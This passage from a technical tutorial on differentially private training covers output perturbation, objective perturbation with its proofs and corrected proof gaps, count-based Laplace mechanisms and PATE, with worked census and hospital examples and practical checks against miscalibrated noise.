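Each gradient on the right has length at most 1, so the left side has length at most 2/n. The penalty makes J strongly convex, which means that its gradient grows by at least Λ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The left side therefore has length at least Λ·‖θ₂ − θ₁‖, and combining the two limits gives

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ 2/(nΛ).

The result depends on all of these assumptions:

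- The model is linear, and the loss depends only on y(θ · x), where x is the input and the label y is 1 or −1.
- Every input has length at most 1.
- The loss is convex and differentiable, with a slope between −1 and 1. Logistic loss qualifies. The usual loss for support vector machines has a corner, so Chaudhuri and colleagues used smoothed versions.
- Λ is positive, and the penalty applies to every parameter.
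- The optimiser reaches the exact minimum.
- Neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record, and n is public. If a blank replaces the record instead, only one gradient remains and the bound halves.

### An example with census data

With 45,000 records, 105 features, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the sensitivity is 2/450, or about 0.0044, and the noise vector has an average length of 105 × 0.0044/0.1, or about 4.7. The numbers of records and features are close to those of Adult, a census dataset that Chaudhuri and colleagues used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

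With all weights at zero, logistic loss is ln 2 for every record and the penalty is zero, so the minimum of the objective is at most ln 2. The penalty at the trained weights, (0.01/2)·‖θ*‖², is therefore also at most ln 2, which means ‖θ*‖ is at most 11.8. On average, the noise is at least 40% as long as the weight vector.

The noise affects predictions less than its length suggests, because only the component of the noise along an input changes that input's score. This component has a standard deviation of at most 0.46 and raises the average logistic loss by at most 0.026. Gaussian noise calibrated with Balle and Wang's exact condition at δ = 10⁻⁶ reduces the average noise length from 4.7 to about 1.7.

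### Trading noise against bias

Doubling Λ halves the noise but pulls the weights closer to zero, which makes the model less able to fit the data. The table shows both effects at ε = 0.1. The lengths are for 45,000 records, and Chaudhuri and colleagues measured the error rates for logistic regression on the Adult dataset.

| Λ | Average noise length | Greatest possible length of the weights | Error without noise | Error with noise |
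|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 467 | 118 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 0.001 | 47 | 37 | 17.6% | 43.1% |
| 0.0032 | 15 | 21 | 19.0% | 31.6% |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| 0.032 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 24.8% | 24.6% |

A model that always predicts the lower income is wrong about 25% of the time, so the best private model is barely useful. At Λ = 0.01 the noise adds less than a percentage point of error. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the strong penalty needed to keep the noise that small.

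More data reduces the noise needed at a given Λ, so the penalty can be weaker. With 4.5 million records, Λ = 0.0001 would give the same noise length of 4.7, and the penalty alone would leave the error near 16.5%. An easier task also helps. When the model had to detect attacks in 70,000 network connections, the lowest error with output perturbation was 3.0%, compared with 0.2% without privacy.

### Bounding the training run instead of the minimum

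An optimiser rarely reaches the exact minimum. In *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) removed the need to reach it by bounding how far one record can move the result of stochastic gradient descent itself. They wanted to add privacy to database software without rewriting its training code.

Imagine two runs on neighbouring datasets that visit the records in the same random order. When both runs process the same record, a step on a smooth convex loss can't push them apart, provided the learning rate η is small enough. When they reach the record that differs, each run moves by at most ηG, where G is the largest possible gradient length, so the gap grows by at most 2ηG. This happens once per pass. After E passes, the sensitivity is at most

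2EGη.

For 45,000 records, G = 1 and η = 1/√45,000, the sensitivity bound is 0.0094 after one pass and 0.094 after ten. Longer training therefore requires more noise if the loss is convex but not strongly convex.

If the loss is strongly convex, every shared step also shrinks the gap. With a learning rate that falls as 1/(Λt) at step t, the sensitivity is at most 2G/(nΛ), however many passes the run makes. G includes the gradient of the penalty, so the code must keep the weights within a fixed radius R. For logistic regression, this gives G = 1 + ΛR. In the census example, R = 11.8 gives a sensitivity of 0.0050, which is 12% above the bound for the exact minimum.

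The proof holds only if the record order and the number of passes do not depend on the data. It covers plain gradient steps but not optimisers such as Adam, whose step sizes depend on earlier gradients.

Wu and colleagues also state that training with batches of b records divides all their bounds by b. This is correct for a constant learning rate but wrong for the strongly convex version. Suppose the records are numbers between −1 and 1, the loss is ½(θ − x)² and the learning rate is 1/t. After any number of complete passes, θ is the average of the records, so replacing one record can move it by 2/n. With batches of 50, the stated bound is 0.08/n, and noise based on it would be 25 times too small. The correct bound remains 2G/(nΛ) because larger batches mean fewer steps, and so a larger learning rate 1/t. Wu and colleagues used batches in their experiments, so their accuracy for strongly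 convex models probably benefited from too little noise.

### Any optimiser, and losses that are not averages

Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, separated the privacy proof from the choice of optimiser. A developer can then use a faster method, as long as it guarantees how close it gets to the minimum. For instance, if the code always continues until the gradient of J is no longer than τ, the result lies within τ/Λ of the minimum. Allowing for that error on both datasets gives a sensitivity of

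2/(nΛ) + 2τ/Λ.

In the census example, τ = 10⁻⁶ adds less than 5% to the noise.

Lowy and Razaviyayn also covered objectives other than the average loss, such as the largest loss on any record, which matters when a model must work for everyone. A single record can determine the largest loss, so the sensitivity bound no longer has a factor of 1/n and more data doesn't reduce the noise. They also analysed tilted losses, which lie between the average and the maximum, and training against deliberately altered inputs.

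The formula they used for Gaussian noise is valid for every ε, but at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ it gives about 38% more noise than Balle and Wang's exact condition requires.

### Repeating the method on a shrinking region

In 2020, Feldman, Koren and Talwar improved accuracy by applying output perturbation in phases. The first phase makes one pass over half the records, averages the parameters from each step and adds noise to the average. The second starts from that noisy result and uses a quarter of the records, with a learning rate four times smaller. Each later phase again halves the number of records and divides the learning rate by four. Each record is used in only one phase, so the privacy losses do not accumulate across phases.

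By the bound above, the sensitivity of one pass is at most 2Gη, so the noise also shrinks fourfold with each phase. Each phase therefore searches a smaller region around the previous answer. The usual error bound for gradient descent contains the term

(starting distance)² / (2ηT),

where T is the number of steps. From one phase to the next, the numerator falls by a factor of 16 and the denominator by a factor of 8, so the error halves. For sufficiently smooth convex losses, the method achieves the best possible rate for the loss on new data, with only about n gradient computations.

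### The product-measure noise

In December 2025, Liu, Ji and colleagues proposed a noise design that appeared to make output perturbation far more accurate, in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*. The noise has a random direction and a separately drawn length, σ|Z|, where Z is a single standard normal draw. At δ = 10⁻⁵ and in high dimensions, they calculate that its average squared length is 1/127 that of classical Gaussian noise. They recommend the design for 14 or more parameters.

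Their experiments included logistic regression on RCV1, a collection of news stories. At ε = 0.1, output perturbation with the new noise reached 95.64% accuracy, above the 93.79% of the non-private model. At ε ≈ 0.003, it reached 74.46%. Classical Gaussian noise reached 65.43% and exactly calibrated Gaussian noise reached 70.80%, both with a weaker privacy guarantee of ε ≈ 0.03.

However, the privacy proof contains an error. It treats the density of the noise vector b as the density of its length times a constant for its direction. The density at a point also includes the factor ‖b‖^(1−p), where p is the number of parameters, because a larger sphere has more surface. The same output requires noise of different lengths for D and D′, so this factor does not cancel in the ratio of the two densities, and its effect grows with p.

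The flaw matters because the noise is often very small. In 8% of releases, |Z| is below 0.1. If the model has many parameters and σ is the value Liu and colleagues prescribe for ε = 0.1, the noise in those releases has a standard deviation below 0.43Δ along any given direction. An attacker who starts at even odds can then distinguish two neighbouring datasets whose trained models are a distance Δ apart with at least 88% accuracy. A true ε of 0.1 would limit the attacker to about 52.5%, apart from rare failures covered by δ.

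Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, derived a lower bound on δ for any noise whose direction is uniformly random. For this design at ε = 0.1, the bound gives a δ of about 0.2 in high dimensions instead of 10⁻⁵. They also proved that, as the dimension grows, no added noise with the same average squared length achieves a smaller δ than Gaussian noise. This holds for all δ below a threshold that is at least 0.65 for ε = 1, which covers every practical setting. They also report a bug in the privacy proof of a related 2024 design by Ji and Li.

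*Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) proved that estimating p averages to a fixed accuracy requires at least on the order of √(p·ln(1/δ))/ε records. The claimed error of the product noise lacks this dependence on δ, which is another reason to doubt the claim.

Liu and colleagues also used the noise in DP-SGD. Membership inference attacks on the trained networks did no better than guessing, but they did about equally badly against Gaussian noise, so they could not have revealed the difference in privacy. The accuracy figures therefore do not show an improvement at equal privacy. For models with few parameters, Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou found noise designs with up to 15% less squared error than both Gaussian noise and the noise in step 4, but the advantage shrinks quickly as the number of parameters rises.

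### Why it fails for neural networks

A neural network's loss can have many minima. If two are almost equally deep, replacing one record can change which is lower and move the solution from one to the other. The distance between them does not shrink as the dataset grows, so there is no equivalent of the sensitivity bound 2/(nΛ). A penalty makes the loss strongly convex only if it outweighs the strongest downward curvature anywhere in the loss, and a penalty that strong would usually prevent the network from learning much.

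Tracking the training run step by step doesn't give a useful bound either. On a non-convex loss, each step can multiply the gap between two runs by up to 1 + ηβ, where η is the learning rate and β limits how fast the gradient changes. If ηβ = 0.1, the bound grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Real runs may stay much closer together, but the noise must be calibrated to the worst case.

A developer could limit the length of the final weights to R, which would keep the sensitivity to at most 2R. For a million parameters at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the required Gaussian noise would then have a length of about 1,300R. A developer can still use output perturbation to train the last layer of a network whose other layers come from public data, because training that layer on fixed features is a convex problem.

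### Mistakes that leave no visible sign

If an assumption fails, the code still adds noise and the model still makes sensible predictions. In the census example, any of these mistakes can make the real ε much larger than the reported one.

- **Unscaled features.** If inputs can have length 50 instead of 1, the true sensitivity can be 50 times higher, and the noise for ε = 0.1 guarantees only ε = 5. Scaling with statistics from the private data is also unsafe. Chaudhuri and colleagues divided each column by its largest value before limiting the length of each row. If that maximum comes from the private records, one person can change everyone else's inputs, so the developer should fix the limits in advance.
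- **Weak or missing regularisation.** Without a penalty, logistic regression has no finite minimum if a line or plane separates the two classes perfectly, and one record can decide whether it does. Leaving only the intercept unpenalised, as some software does, also invalidates the proof.
- **A different scale for Λ.** Liu and colleagues write the penalty as (Λ/2n)·‖θ‖², for which the sensitivity is 2G/Λ. Using 2/(nΛ) with that penalty would make the noise 45,000 times too small.
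- **Early stopping.** If training stops when the gradient has length 0.001, each solution can be 0.1 from its minimum. Together these errors can add 0.2 to the sensitivity, 45 times the 0.0044 that the noise covers.
- **Choosing Λ by its accuracy on private data.** This leaks information here just as it does with DP-SGD. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend tuning on public data from the same distribution or using a private selection method.

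A developer can catch some of these errors by training without noise on two artificial datasets that differ in one extreme record. If the two sets of trained parameters differ by more than the stated bound, the bound is wrong. A smaller difference does not prove the bound right, because another pair of datasets might produce a difference that exceeds it.

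## Objective perturbation: adding noise to the loss before minimising it

Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the loss, which tilts the loss surface in a random direction, and releases the parameters that minimise the tilted loss. The noise is therefore added before minimisation, rather than after it as in output perturbation. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed the method for logistic regression in 2008. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, the 2011 paper that also set out output perturbation, corrected an error in their argument and extended the method to other linear classifiers.

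1. Scale every input vector to length at most 1, fix the penalty strength Λ without looking at the data, and find c, the largest second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score θ · x. For logistic loss, c is 1/4.
2. Compute ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + c/(nΛ)). If ε′ is not positive, raise Λ to c/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)) and set ε′ = ε/2.
3. Draw a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2).
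4. Release the θ that minimises the average loss plus (Λ/2)‖θ‖² plus (b · θ)/n.

In the earlier census example, with 45,000 records, 105 features, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, step 2 subtracts only 0.001 from ε. The noise vector has an average length of 2p/ε′, or about 2,120, so the tilt has an average slope of 2,120/45,000 = 0.047.

The conditions are stricter than for output perturbation, because the loss must have a bounded second derivative as well as a bounded first. The penalty must be strongly convex and twice differentiable, which rules out the sum of absolute weights that analysts use to obtain sparse models. For support vector machines, Chaudhuri and colleagues again used smoothed losses. In one version, the bound on the second derivative, c, is 1/(2h), where h sets the width of the smoothed region. A smaller h keeps the smoothed loss closer to the original but raises c.

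Step 2 can also reduce accuracy by leading to more noise than necessary. For the census data at ε = 0.1, Λ = 0.00011 leaves ε′ at about 0.0015, so the noise vector has an average length of about 140,000. Raising Λ to 0.00022, as the second branch does, gives ε′ = 0.05 and an average length of 4,200. The choice of branch does not depend on the data, so the developer can choose the second whenever it gives less noise.

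### The privacy proof

Let F(θ) be the sum of the losses on dataset D plus (nΛ/2)‖θ‖². Multiplying the objective in step 4 by n gives F(θ) + b · θ, which has the same minimum. The gradient is zero there, so

b = −∇F(θ).

Anyone who knew the whole dataset could therefore work backwards from the released parameters to the noise. Each θ corresponds to exactly one noise vector, b for dataset D and b′ for its neighbour D′. The density of the output θ is the density of that noise vector multiplied by a factor for how much the map from noise to parameters compresses space. The ratio of the output densities for D and D′ is then

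[density of b / density of b′] × [det A / det A′],

where A and A′ are the matrices of second derivatives of F at θ for the two datasets.

The two noise vectors, b and b′, differ only by the gradients of the old and new records at θ. Each gradient has length at most 1, so b and b′ are at most 2 apart, and the noise part of the ratio is at most e^(ε′).

The determinant part arises because the same amount of noise moves the minimum less where the loss is more curved. If the total curvature in one direction is 450, noise values in a range of width 1 produce parameters in a range of width 1/450. If a record raises the curvature to 450.25, the parameter range shrinks slightly and the probability density rises by 0.06%. In a linear model, a record adds curvature only along its own input vector, by at most c, while the penalty keeps the curvature at nΛ or more in every direction. Chaudhuri and colleagues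 use this to show that replacing a record changes the determinant by at most a factor of (1 + c/(nΛ))². Step 2 subtracts the logarithm of that factor from ε, so the product of the two parts is at most e^ε.

### Why it usually beats output perturbation

Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the loss, which moves the minimum to the point where the slope of the original loss cancels the slope of that term. The more sharply the loss curves, the less the minimum moves. Output perturbation instead adds a random vector to the trained parameters, and the length of that vector does not depend on the shape of the loss.

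In a direction where the penalty has curvature 0.01 and the data's own loss has curvature 0.09, a tilt of 0.02 moves the minimum by 0.02/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.2. Output perturbation has to calibrate its noise as if the penalty supplied all the curvature, so the matching noise moves the parameter by 0.02/0.01 = 2. The extra loss grows with the square of the distance, and is 0.002 for objective perturbation and 0.2 for output perturbation.

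If the data's loss is almost flat in some direction, objective perturbation moves the parameters about as far in that direction as output perturbation would. The move does less harm there than in a direction where the loss curves sharply, because it has little effect on predictions for similar data.

The advantage of objective perturbation depends on how the data's curvature compares with the penalty Λ. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the curvatures in all directions add up to at most 0.25. With 105 features, the average is at most 0.0024 per feature, which is small compared with a penalty of 0.01 but more than twice a penalty of 0.001. Objective perturbation should therefore help most when the penalty is weak.

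Objective perturbation also has better theoretical bounds on difficult problems. Suppose we want a classifier whose loss is within e of that of a reference classifier with weights of length R. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main privacy term in the 2011 bounds on the number of records needed is pR²/(e^1.5·ε) for output perturbation and pR/(eε) for objective perturbation. With R = 10 and e = 0.01, the term for objective perturbation is 100 times smaller. Both bounds are upper limits on the data needed, so the real difference may be smaller.

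### The 2011 experiments

Chaudhuri and colleagues compared the methods at ε = 0.1 on the same two datasets as before, Adult (census data) and KDDCup99 (network connections). The table gives each method's error rate, in percent, at its best Λ.

| Data and model | No privacy | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 15.3 | 24.0 | 21.6 |
| Adult, smoothed support vector machine | 15.2 | 23.8 | 20.5 |
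| KDDCup99, logistic regression | 0.16 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| KDDCup99, smoothed support vector machine | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Always predicting the lower income gives a 25% error on the Adult dataset. Logistic regression without privacy lowers that error by almost 10 percentage points. At this ε, objective perturbation lowers it by 3.4 points and output perturbation by 1.

The results for different penalties fit the curvature argument. For logistic regression on the Adult dataset, reducing Λ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the error rate from 23.1% to 23.7% with objective perturbation and from 24.0% to 43.1% with output perturbation. Objective perturbation did best at Λ = 0.0032, about a third of the best penalty for output perturbation.

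At the three smallest penalties, objective perturbation had an error rate of 82.5% for logistic regression on Adult. The three rates are identical because step 2 raises all three penalties to the same value, but the rate itself looks wrong. The noise is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so even overwhelming noise should give an average error near 50%. Reused random draws or a solver that had not converged might explain the higher rate. The best results came from larger penalties.

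In these comparisons, Chaudhuri and colleagues also chose Λ by its measured error, without counting the privacy loss. In a further test on KDDCup99 at ε = 0.01 and 0.05, they tuned Λ privately by training each candidate on a separate part of the data. Objective perturbation was again more accurate in every case. They could not repeat this test on Adult because the dataset was too small to divide.

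### Gaussian noise and the gap in its proof

Kifer, Smith and Thakurta (2012), in *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression*, replaced the original noise with Gaussian noise, whose length grows with √p instead of p. The method minimises

[sum of the losses] + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + b · θ,

where λ equals nΛ in the earlier notation and each coordinate of b has standard deviation s. If no record's loss has a gradient longer than L or a curvature above β, their theorem gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy when

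λ ≥ 2β/ε and s ≥ L·√(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε.

Here neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record. For the census example with δ = 10⁻⁶, the conditions are λ ≥ 5 and s ≥ 108. Setting Λ = 0.01 gives λ = 450, which satisfies the first condition.

The 2012 proof has a gap that went unnoticed for about a decade. Adding a record changes the noise vector b behind a given output by g, the gradient of that record's loss at θ. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss then contains the term (b · g)/s². The gradient g depends on b through θ, but the proof treats g as independent of b. If g were fixed in advance, b · g would be a single normal draw with standard deviation at most Ls. For some losses, however, g might tend to point along b, and b · g could then be as large as about Ls√p.

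Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, identified the error and credited Agarwal, Kale, Singh and Thakurta with finding it independently the same year. They also showed why the method remains sound for generalised linear models, where the loss on a record depends on the parameters only through the score θ · x. The gradient g is then a multiple of x, and x does not depend on the noise. The noise can still affect the size and sign of that multiple, but b · g is at most L·|b · x|, which does not grow with the number of parameters.

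Chaudhuri and colleagues' proof avoids this problem. It covers linear models and uses only the maximum distance between b and b′, regardless of their directions.

For generalised linear models, Redberg and colleagues derived a much tighter guarantee. Provided that λ > β, let

ε* = ε − |ln(1 − β/λ)|.

If ε* is at least L²/(2s²), the method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

δ = 2·[Φ(L/2s − ε*s/L) − e^(ε*)·Φ(−L/2s − ε*s/L)].

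This is Balle and Wang's exact Gaussian condition, except that the determinant part reduces ε slightly, and δ doubles because the proof must cover both signs of g. In the census example, s falls from 108 to about 38.

No analysis could reduce the required s much further. If the loss on a record is x · θ, a dataset containing only that record gives θ = −(x + b)/λ, which is the ordinary Gaussian mechanism applied to x. That mechanism needs s of about 36 for the same guarantee.

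For other convex losses, Redberg and colleagues proved a bound that grows with the number of parameters. With s = 38 and 105 parameters, the determinant part can contribute 0.06 to the privacy loss, and the term containing b · g typically contributes up to 0.27. The bound therefore cannot guarantee ε = 0.1, although the method's true privacy loss may be smaller than the bound.

They also suggest choosing λ without using the data, by taking the smallest λ for which s is no more than 1.3 times what the ordinary Gaussian mechanism would need. For the census example, this gives s of about 47 and λ of about 12, or Λ = 0.00027. The extra noise allows a much weaker penalty, which reduces bias.

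### Stopping before the exact minimum

The privacy proof assumes that the gradient of the perturbed loss is exactly zero at the released parameters, so that the noise vector b can be computed from the parameters and the data. A practical solver stops when the gradient is small but not zero, and the remaining gradient depends on the data and on the solver's path. The proof then no longer applies, even if the parameters match the exact minimum to several decimal places.

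*Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Iyengar, Near and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement with Approximate Minima Perturbation, which adds two steps to objective perturbation and works with any off-the-shelf solver.

1. Run the solver on the tilted loss until the whole gradient, including the penalty and the tilt, has length at most τ.
2. Add a small amount of Gaussian noise to the parameters and release them.

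As with output perturbation, the solver's answer then lies within τ/λ of the exact minimum. Redberg and colleagues treat the result as two private releases. The tilt protects the first, the exact minimum, and the added noise protects the second, the solver's error. That error changes by at most 2τ/λ between neighbouring datasets.

With λ = 450 and τ = 0.01, this sensitivity is 0.000044. Output noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight is more than 200 times larger, so it uses little of the privacy budget. The noise vector's length is about 0.1, small compared with a weight vector whose length can reach 11.8.

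The developer can try several solvers or learning rates on the same perturbed loss without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as only one answer is released and it meets the tolerance. This does not apply to trying different values of λ, s or τ, because the guarantee depends on them.

Iyengar and colleagues presented the method as suitable for all convex losses. According to Redberg and colleagues, they were the first to acknowledge that objective perturbation requires a generalised linear model, but their proof also overlooked how g depends on the noise. The corrected analysis covers generalised linear models.

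Redberg and colleagues also extended the method to losses with unbounded gradients, such as squared error, by clipping each record's gradient to length C. In a generalised linear model, the clipped gradients are the true gradients of another convex loss, so the rest of the proof still works. With a suitable solver, their version needs on the order of n ln n gradient computations to achieve the best possible error rate, while the noisy gradient descent of Bassily and colleagues needs on the order of n².

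### Releasing the result of a fixed number of steps

In October 2026, Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, showed that the second dose of noise is sometimes unnecessary. Their method draws one Gaussian vector z and runs plain gradient descent from θ = 0, adding the same z to the gradient at every step:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η·(∇J(θₖ) + z),

where J is the average loss plus (Λ/2)‖θ‖². After N steps it releases θ_N.

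The gradient is not exactly zero when the run stops, so the proof must use another way to match outputs with noise vectors. Watkins and Arora show that, after enough steps, different noise vectors within a large ball always lead to different outputs. The density argument then works as before, with corrections that shrink geometrically as N grows. The small probability that z falls outside the ball counts towards δ.

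The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The model is a generalised linear model with bounded inputs, and Λ is positive.
- The loss is convex, its first two derivatives with respect to the score are bounded, and the second cannot change too quickly. Logistic loss qualifies.
- Every step uses the full dataset, and the learning rate is at most 1/(Λ + c) when inputs have length at most 1.
- The number of steps is a public constant above a threshold that grows roughly in proportion to (Λ + c)/Λ.
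- The starting point does not depend on the data or the noise.

Privacy can fail if the last condition is not met. For a linear loss, Watkins and Arora construct a run that starts at a positive multiple of z and uses a learning rate at which the noise in the starting point exactly cancels the noise in the gradients. The output is then deterministic and reveals the difference between neighbouring datasets.

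In an example of logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 features and Λ = 0.01, each coordinate of z has a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵, five times the most that replacing one record can change the average gradient. The theorem requires 1,319 steps. At 1,500 steps it gives ε = 1 with δ = 5.2 × 10⁻⁸, and a more detailed version gives ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁷ after 519 steps.

Their analysis also halves the amount of ε that the 2011 proof reserves for the determinant. Chaudhuri and colleagues allowed one factor of 1 + c/(nΛ) for removing the old record and another for adding the new one. Comparing each dataset with the records they share shows that one factor is enough. In the census example with Λ = 0.0001, this reduces the reserved amount from 0.108 to 0.054. When ε = 0.1, that leaves 0.046 for the noise without a stronger penalty.

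The main benefit is a simpler release, which needs no output noise or convergence test. The drawback is the amount of computation required. For the census example, I calculate a threshold of about 1,200 steps at Λ = 0.01 and 15,000 at Λ = 0.001. In the setting that Watkins and Arora analyse, the number of gradient computations grows as n^1.5 ln n, compared with n ln n for the best approximate solvers. Their theorem also doesn't cover Adam, random batches or the faster solvers that developers normally use for logistic regression.

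### Checks before relying on the guarantee

Objective perturbation shares several risks with output perturbation, including unscaled inputs, an unpenalised intercept and a penalty tuned on private data. It also requires checks that output perturbation does not.

- Confirm that the loss depends on the parameters through one score. Standard logistic regression passes, but the usual version for several classes does not, because it combines several scores. A developer can instead train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and divide the privacy budget among them.
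- Include the intercept when bounding the inputs. Adding a constant feature of 1 to an input of length 1 raises its length to √2, which is why Redberg and colleagues used √2 as their clipping threshold.
- Match the noise to the scale of the loss. The tilt is b · θ if the code sums the losses and (b · θ)/n if it averages them. Using the second with summed losses would make the noise 45,000 times too small in the census example.
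- Match the theorem to the definition of neighbouring datasets. The 2011 method and the October 2026 analysis cover replacing a record, whereas the formula from Redberg and colleagues covers adding or removing one.
- Subtract the determinant cost from ε. In the main text, Redberg and colleagues' theorem subtracts ln(1 − β/λ), which is negative and so would raise ε. The proof in their appendix has the absolute value, as given above.
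- Use the noise distribution that the proof assumes. Liu and colleagues also used their product noise for objective perturbation and reported better accuracy, but the flaw in its privacy proof applies here too.
- Leave the parameters unconstrained. If the solver keeps each weight within fixed limits, many different noise vectors can lead to the same point on the boundary, and the proofs above do not cover that case.
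- Draw new noise for every model and keep it secret. If two models share the same b, both satisfy b = −∇F(θ), each with its own F and θ. An attacker can set the two gradients equal and obtain an equation about the data that contains no noise.
- Compute −∇F(θ) separately from the training code, before adding any output noise, and compare it with b. For Approximate Minima Perturbation the two should differ by at most τ. A larger difference indicates a mistake in the scale, the penalty or the stopping rule. The result of this test must stay private, because it depends on the data and the noise.

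## Laplace and exponential mechanisms for statistics, votes and model selection

Some models depend on the training data only through a short list of counts or sums. A developer can add noise to these and build the model from the noisy values. The model then needs no privacy proof of its own, because everything after the noise is added is post-processing.

### Models built from counts

A naive Bayes classifier combines how common each class is with how common each feature is within that class. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 patients wants to predict diabetes, which 412 of them have, from 20 yes-or-no symptoms. The classifier needs the number of patients with and without diabetes, and the number in each group who have each symptom. Adding one patient raises one group total and up to 20 symptom counts by 1 each, so the counts change by at most 21 in total. Adding Laplace noise of scale 21/ε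 to every count therefore gives pure differential privacy.

At ε = 1 this noise has a standard deviation of about 30. If 206 of the diabetic patients report thirst, an error of 30 in that count shifts the share of diabetic patients with thirst by 7 percentage points. The same error shifts a share of the 9,588 other patients by only 0.3 points, so the estimated shares are less accurate for the rarer class.

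For Gaussian noise the sensitivity is only √21, or about 4.6. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and exact calibration, the standard deviation is 19, compared with 30 for Laplace noise. At these settings, Gaussian noise is smaller than Laplace noise when a record can change nine or more counts. Laplace noise is better when a record can change fewer counts, or when δ must be zero.

### Linear regression and the functional mechanism

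Linear regression minimises the sum of (y − θ · x)², where x holds a record's inputs and y is the number to predict. Multiplying out the square shows that the data enter only through the sums of y², of y times each input, and of each product of two inputs. Anyone with noisy versions of these sums can fit the regression with any penalty, or on any subset of the inputs, without further privacy loss.

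Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) extended this idea to other losses in *Functional Mechanism*. They write the total loss as a polynomial in the parameters, add Laplace noise to every coefficient and release the parameters that minimise the noisy polynomial. Unlike in objective perturbation, the noisy loss is itself private, so the solver can stop early without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Their example has one input and three records, (1, 0.4), (0.9, 0.3) and (−0.5, −1). The total loss is 2.06θ² − 2.34θ + 1.25, which is smallest at θ = 0.57. For p inputs they set the sensitivity to 2(p + 1)², which is 8 here. At ε = 1, Laplace noise of scale 8 makes the coefficient of θ² negative 39% of the time, and the loss then has no minimum. With 3,000 records in the same proportions, the noise moves the minimum by about 0.004.

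If the noisy polynomial has no minimum, a developer can add a penalty or remove the directions that curve downwards. Both repairs use only the noisy coefficients. Redrawing the noise until a minimum exists can double ε, because the chance of a redraw depends on the data.

The published sensitivity is also much too high for records with many inputs. It allows every input to equal 1 at once, although the method first scales each record's inputs to a Euclidean length of at most 1. Their absolute values then add up to at most √p, which gives a sensitivity of 2(√p + 1)². The table shows the standard deviation of the noise on each coefficient at ε = 1.

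| Inputs | Laplace, published limit | Laplace, tighter limit | Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| 10 | 342 | 49 | 22 |
| 100 | 28,900 | 342 | 22 |

With 45,000 records and 100 inputs, the coefficients of the squared parameters average at most 450. Laplace noise would obscure most of them even under the tighter limit, while Gaussian noise would leave them usable.

Logistic loss is not a polynomial, so Zhang and colleagues replace ln(1 + e^z) with ln 2 + z/2 + z²/8, where z is the model's score. They bound the resulting error in the average loss by 0.015, but only for scores between −1 and 1. A correct prediction with a score of 5 has a true loss of 0.007 and an approximate loss of 1.32. The approximation therefore penalises confident correct predictions, and more data does not remove this bias. Objective perturbation avoids the approximation. It can handle standard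 logistic regression because the loss is convex, although Zhang and colleagues ruled it out on the grounds that the loss was not.

### PATE: noisy votes among models

Neural networks do not reduce to a few sums, so Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) counts their predictions as votes and adds noise to the count. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced PATE in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*.

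1. Split the private records into separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each part by any method.
2. Show the teachers an unlabelled public example and count their votes for each label.
3. Add Laplace noise to every count and keep only the label with the highest result.
4. Train a new model, the student, on public examples labelled this way, and release only the student.

Each record is used to train one teacher, so it can change at most one vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. The sensitivity is 2, so Laplace noise of scale 20 gives ε = 2/20 = 0.1 per label. The paper's experimental section gives 0.05, but its theorem gives 0.1. If all of a user's records go to the same teacher, the guarantee covers all of them together.

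Suppose 250 teacher models classify a handwritten digit, and 200 vote for 7, 30 for 1 and 20 for 9. With Laplace noise of scale 20 added to each label's count, a wrong label wins at most 0.2% of the time. If the vote is instead 130 to 120, the runner-up overtakes the leader 38% of the time.

Strong composition gives a worst-case guarantee of ε = 5.80 for 100 such labels at δ = 10⁻⁵. Papernot and colleagues reported 2.04 because their accountant computes a smaller privacy loss when the teachers agree. In the vote with 200 teachers for 7, the log moment at λ = 8 falls from 0.36 to 0.004. But the lower ε is valid only for datasets on which the teachers agree, and it depends on the private records, so publishing it can leak information. A developer has to add noise to ε before releasing it. The ε values published in 2016 do not include this noise.

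Each MNIST teacher trained on only about 240 images, and the teachers averaged 84% accuracy. Their noisy vote was 93% accurate, and the student reached 98.0% after training on 100 labels from the vote and several thousand unlabelled images.

### Selective answers and later results

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) switched to Gaussian noise and had the teachers answer only when enough of them agreed. The code adds noise to the highest vote count and compares the result with a threshold. If the result passes, the code adds fresh, smaller noise to the vote counts to choose the label. Otherwise, it discards the example.

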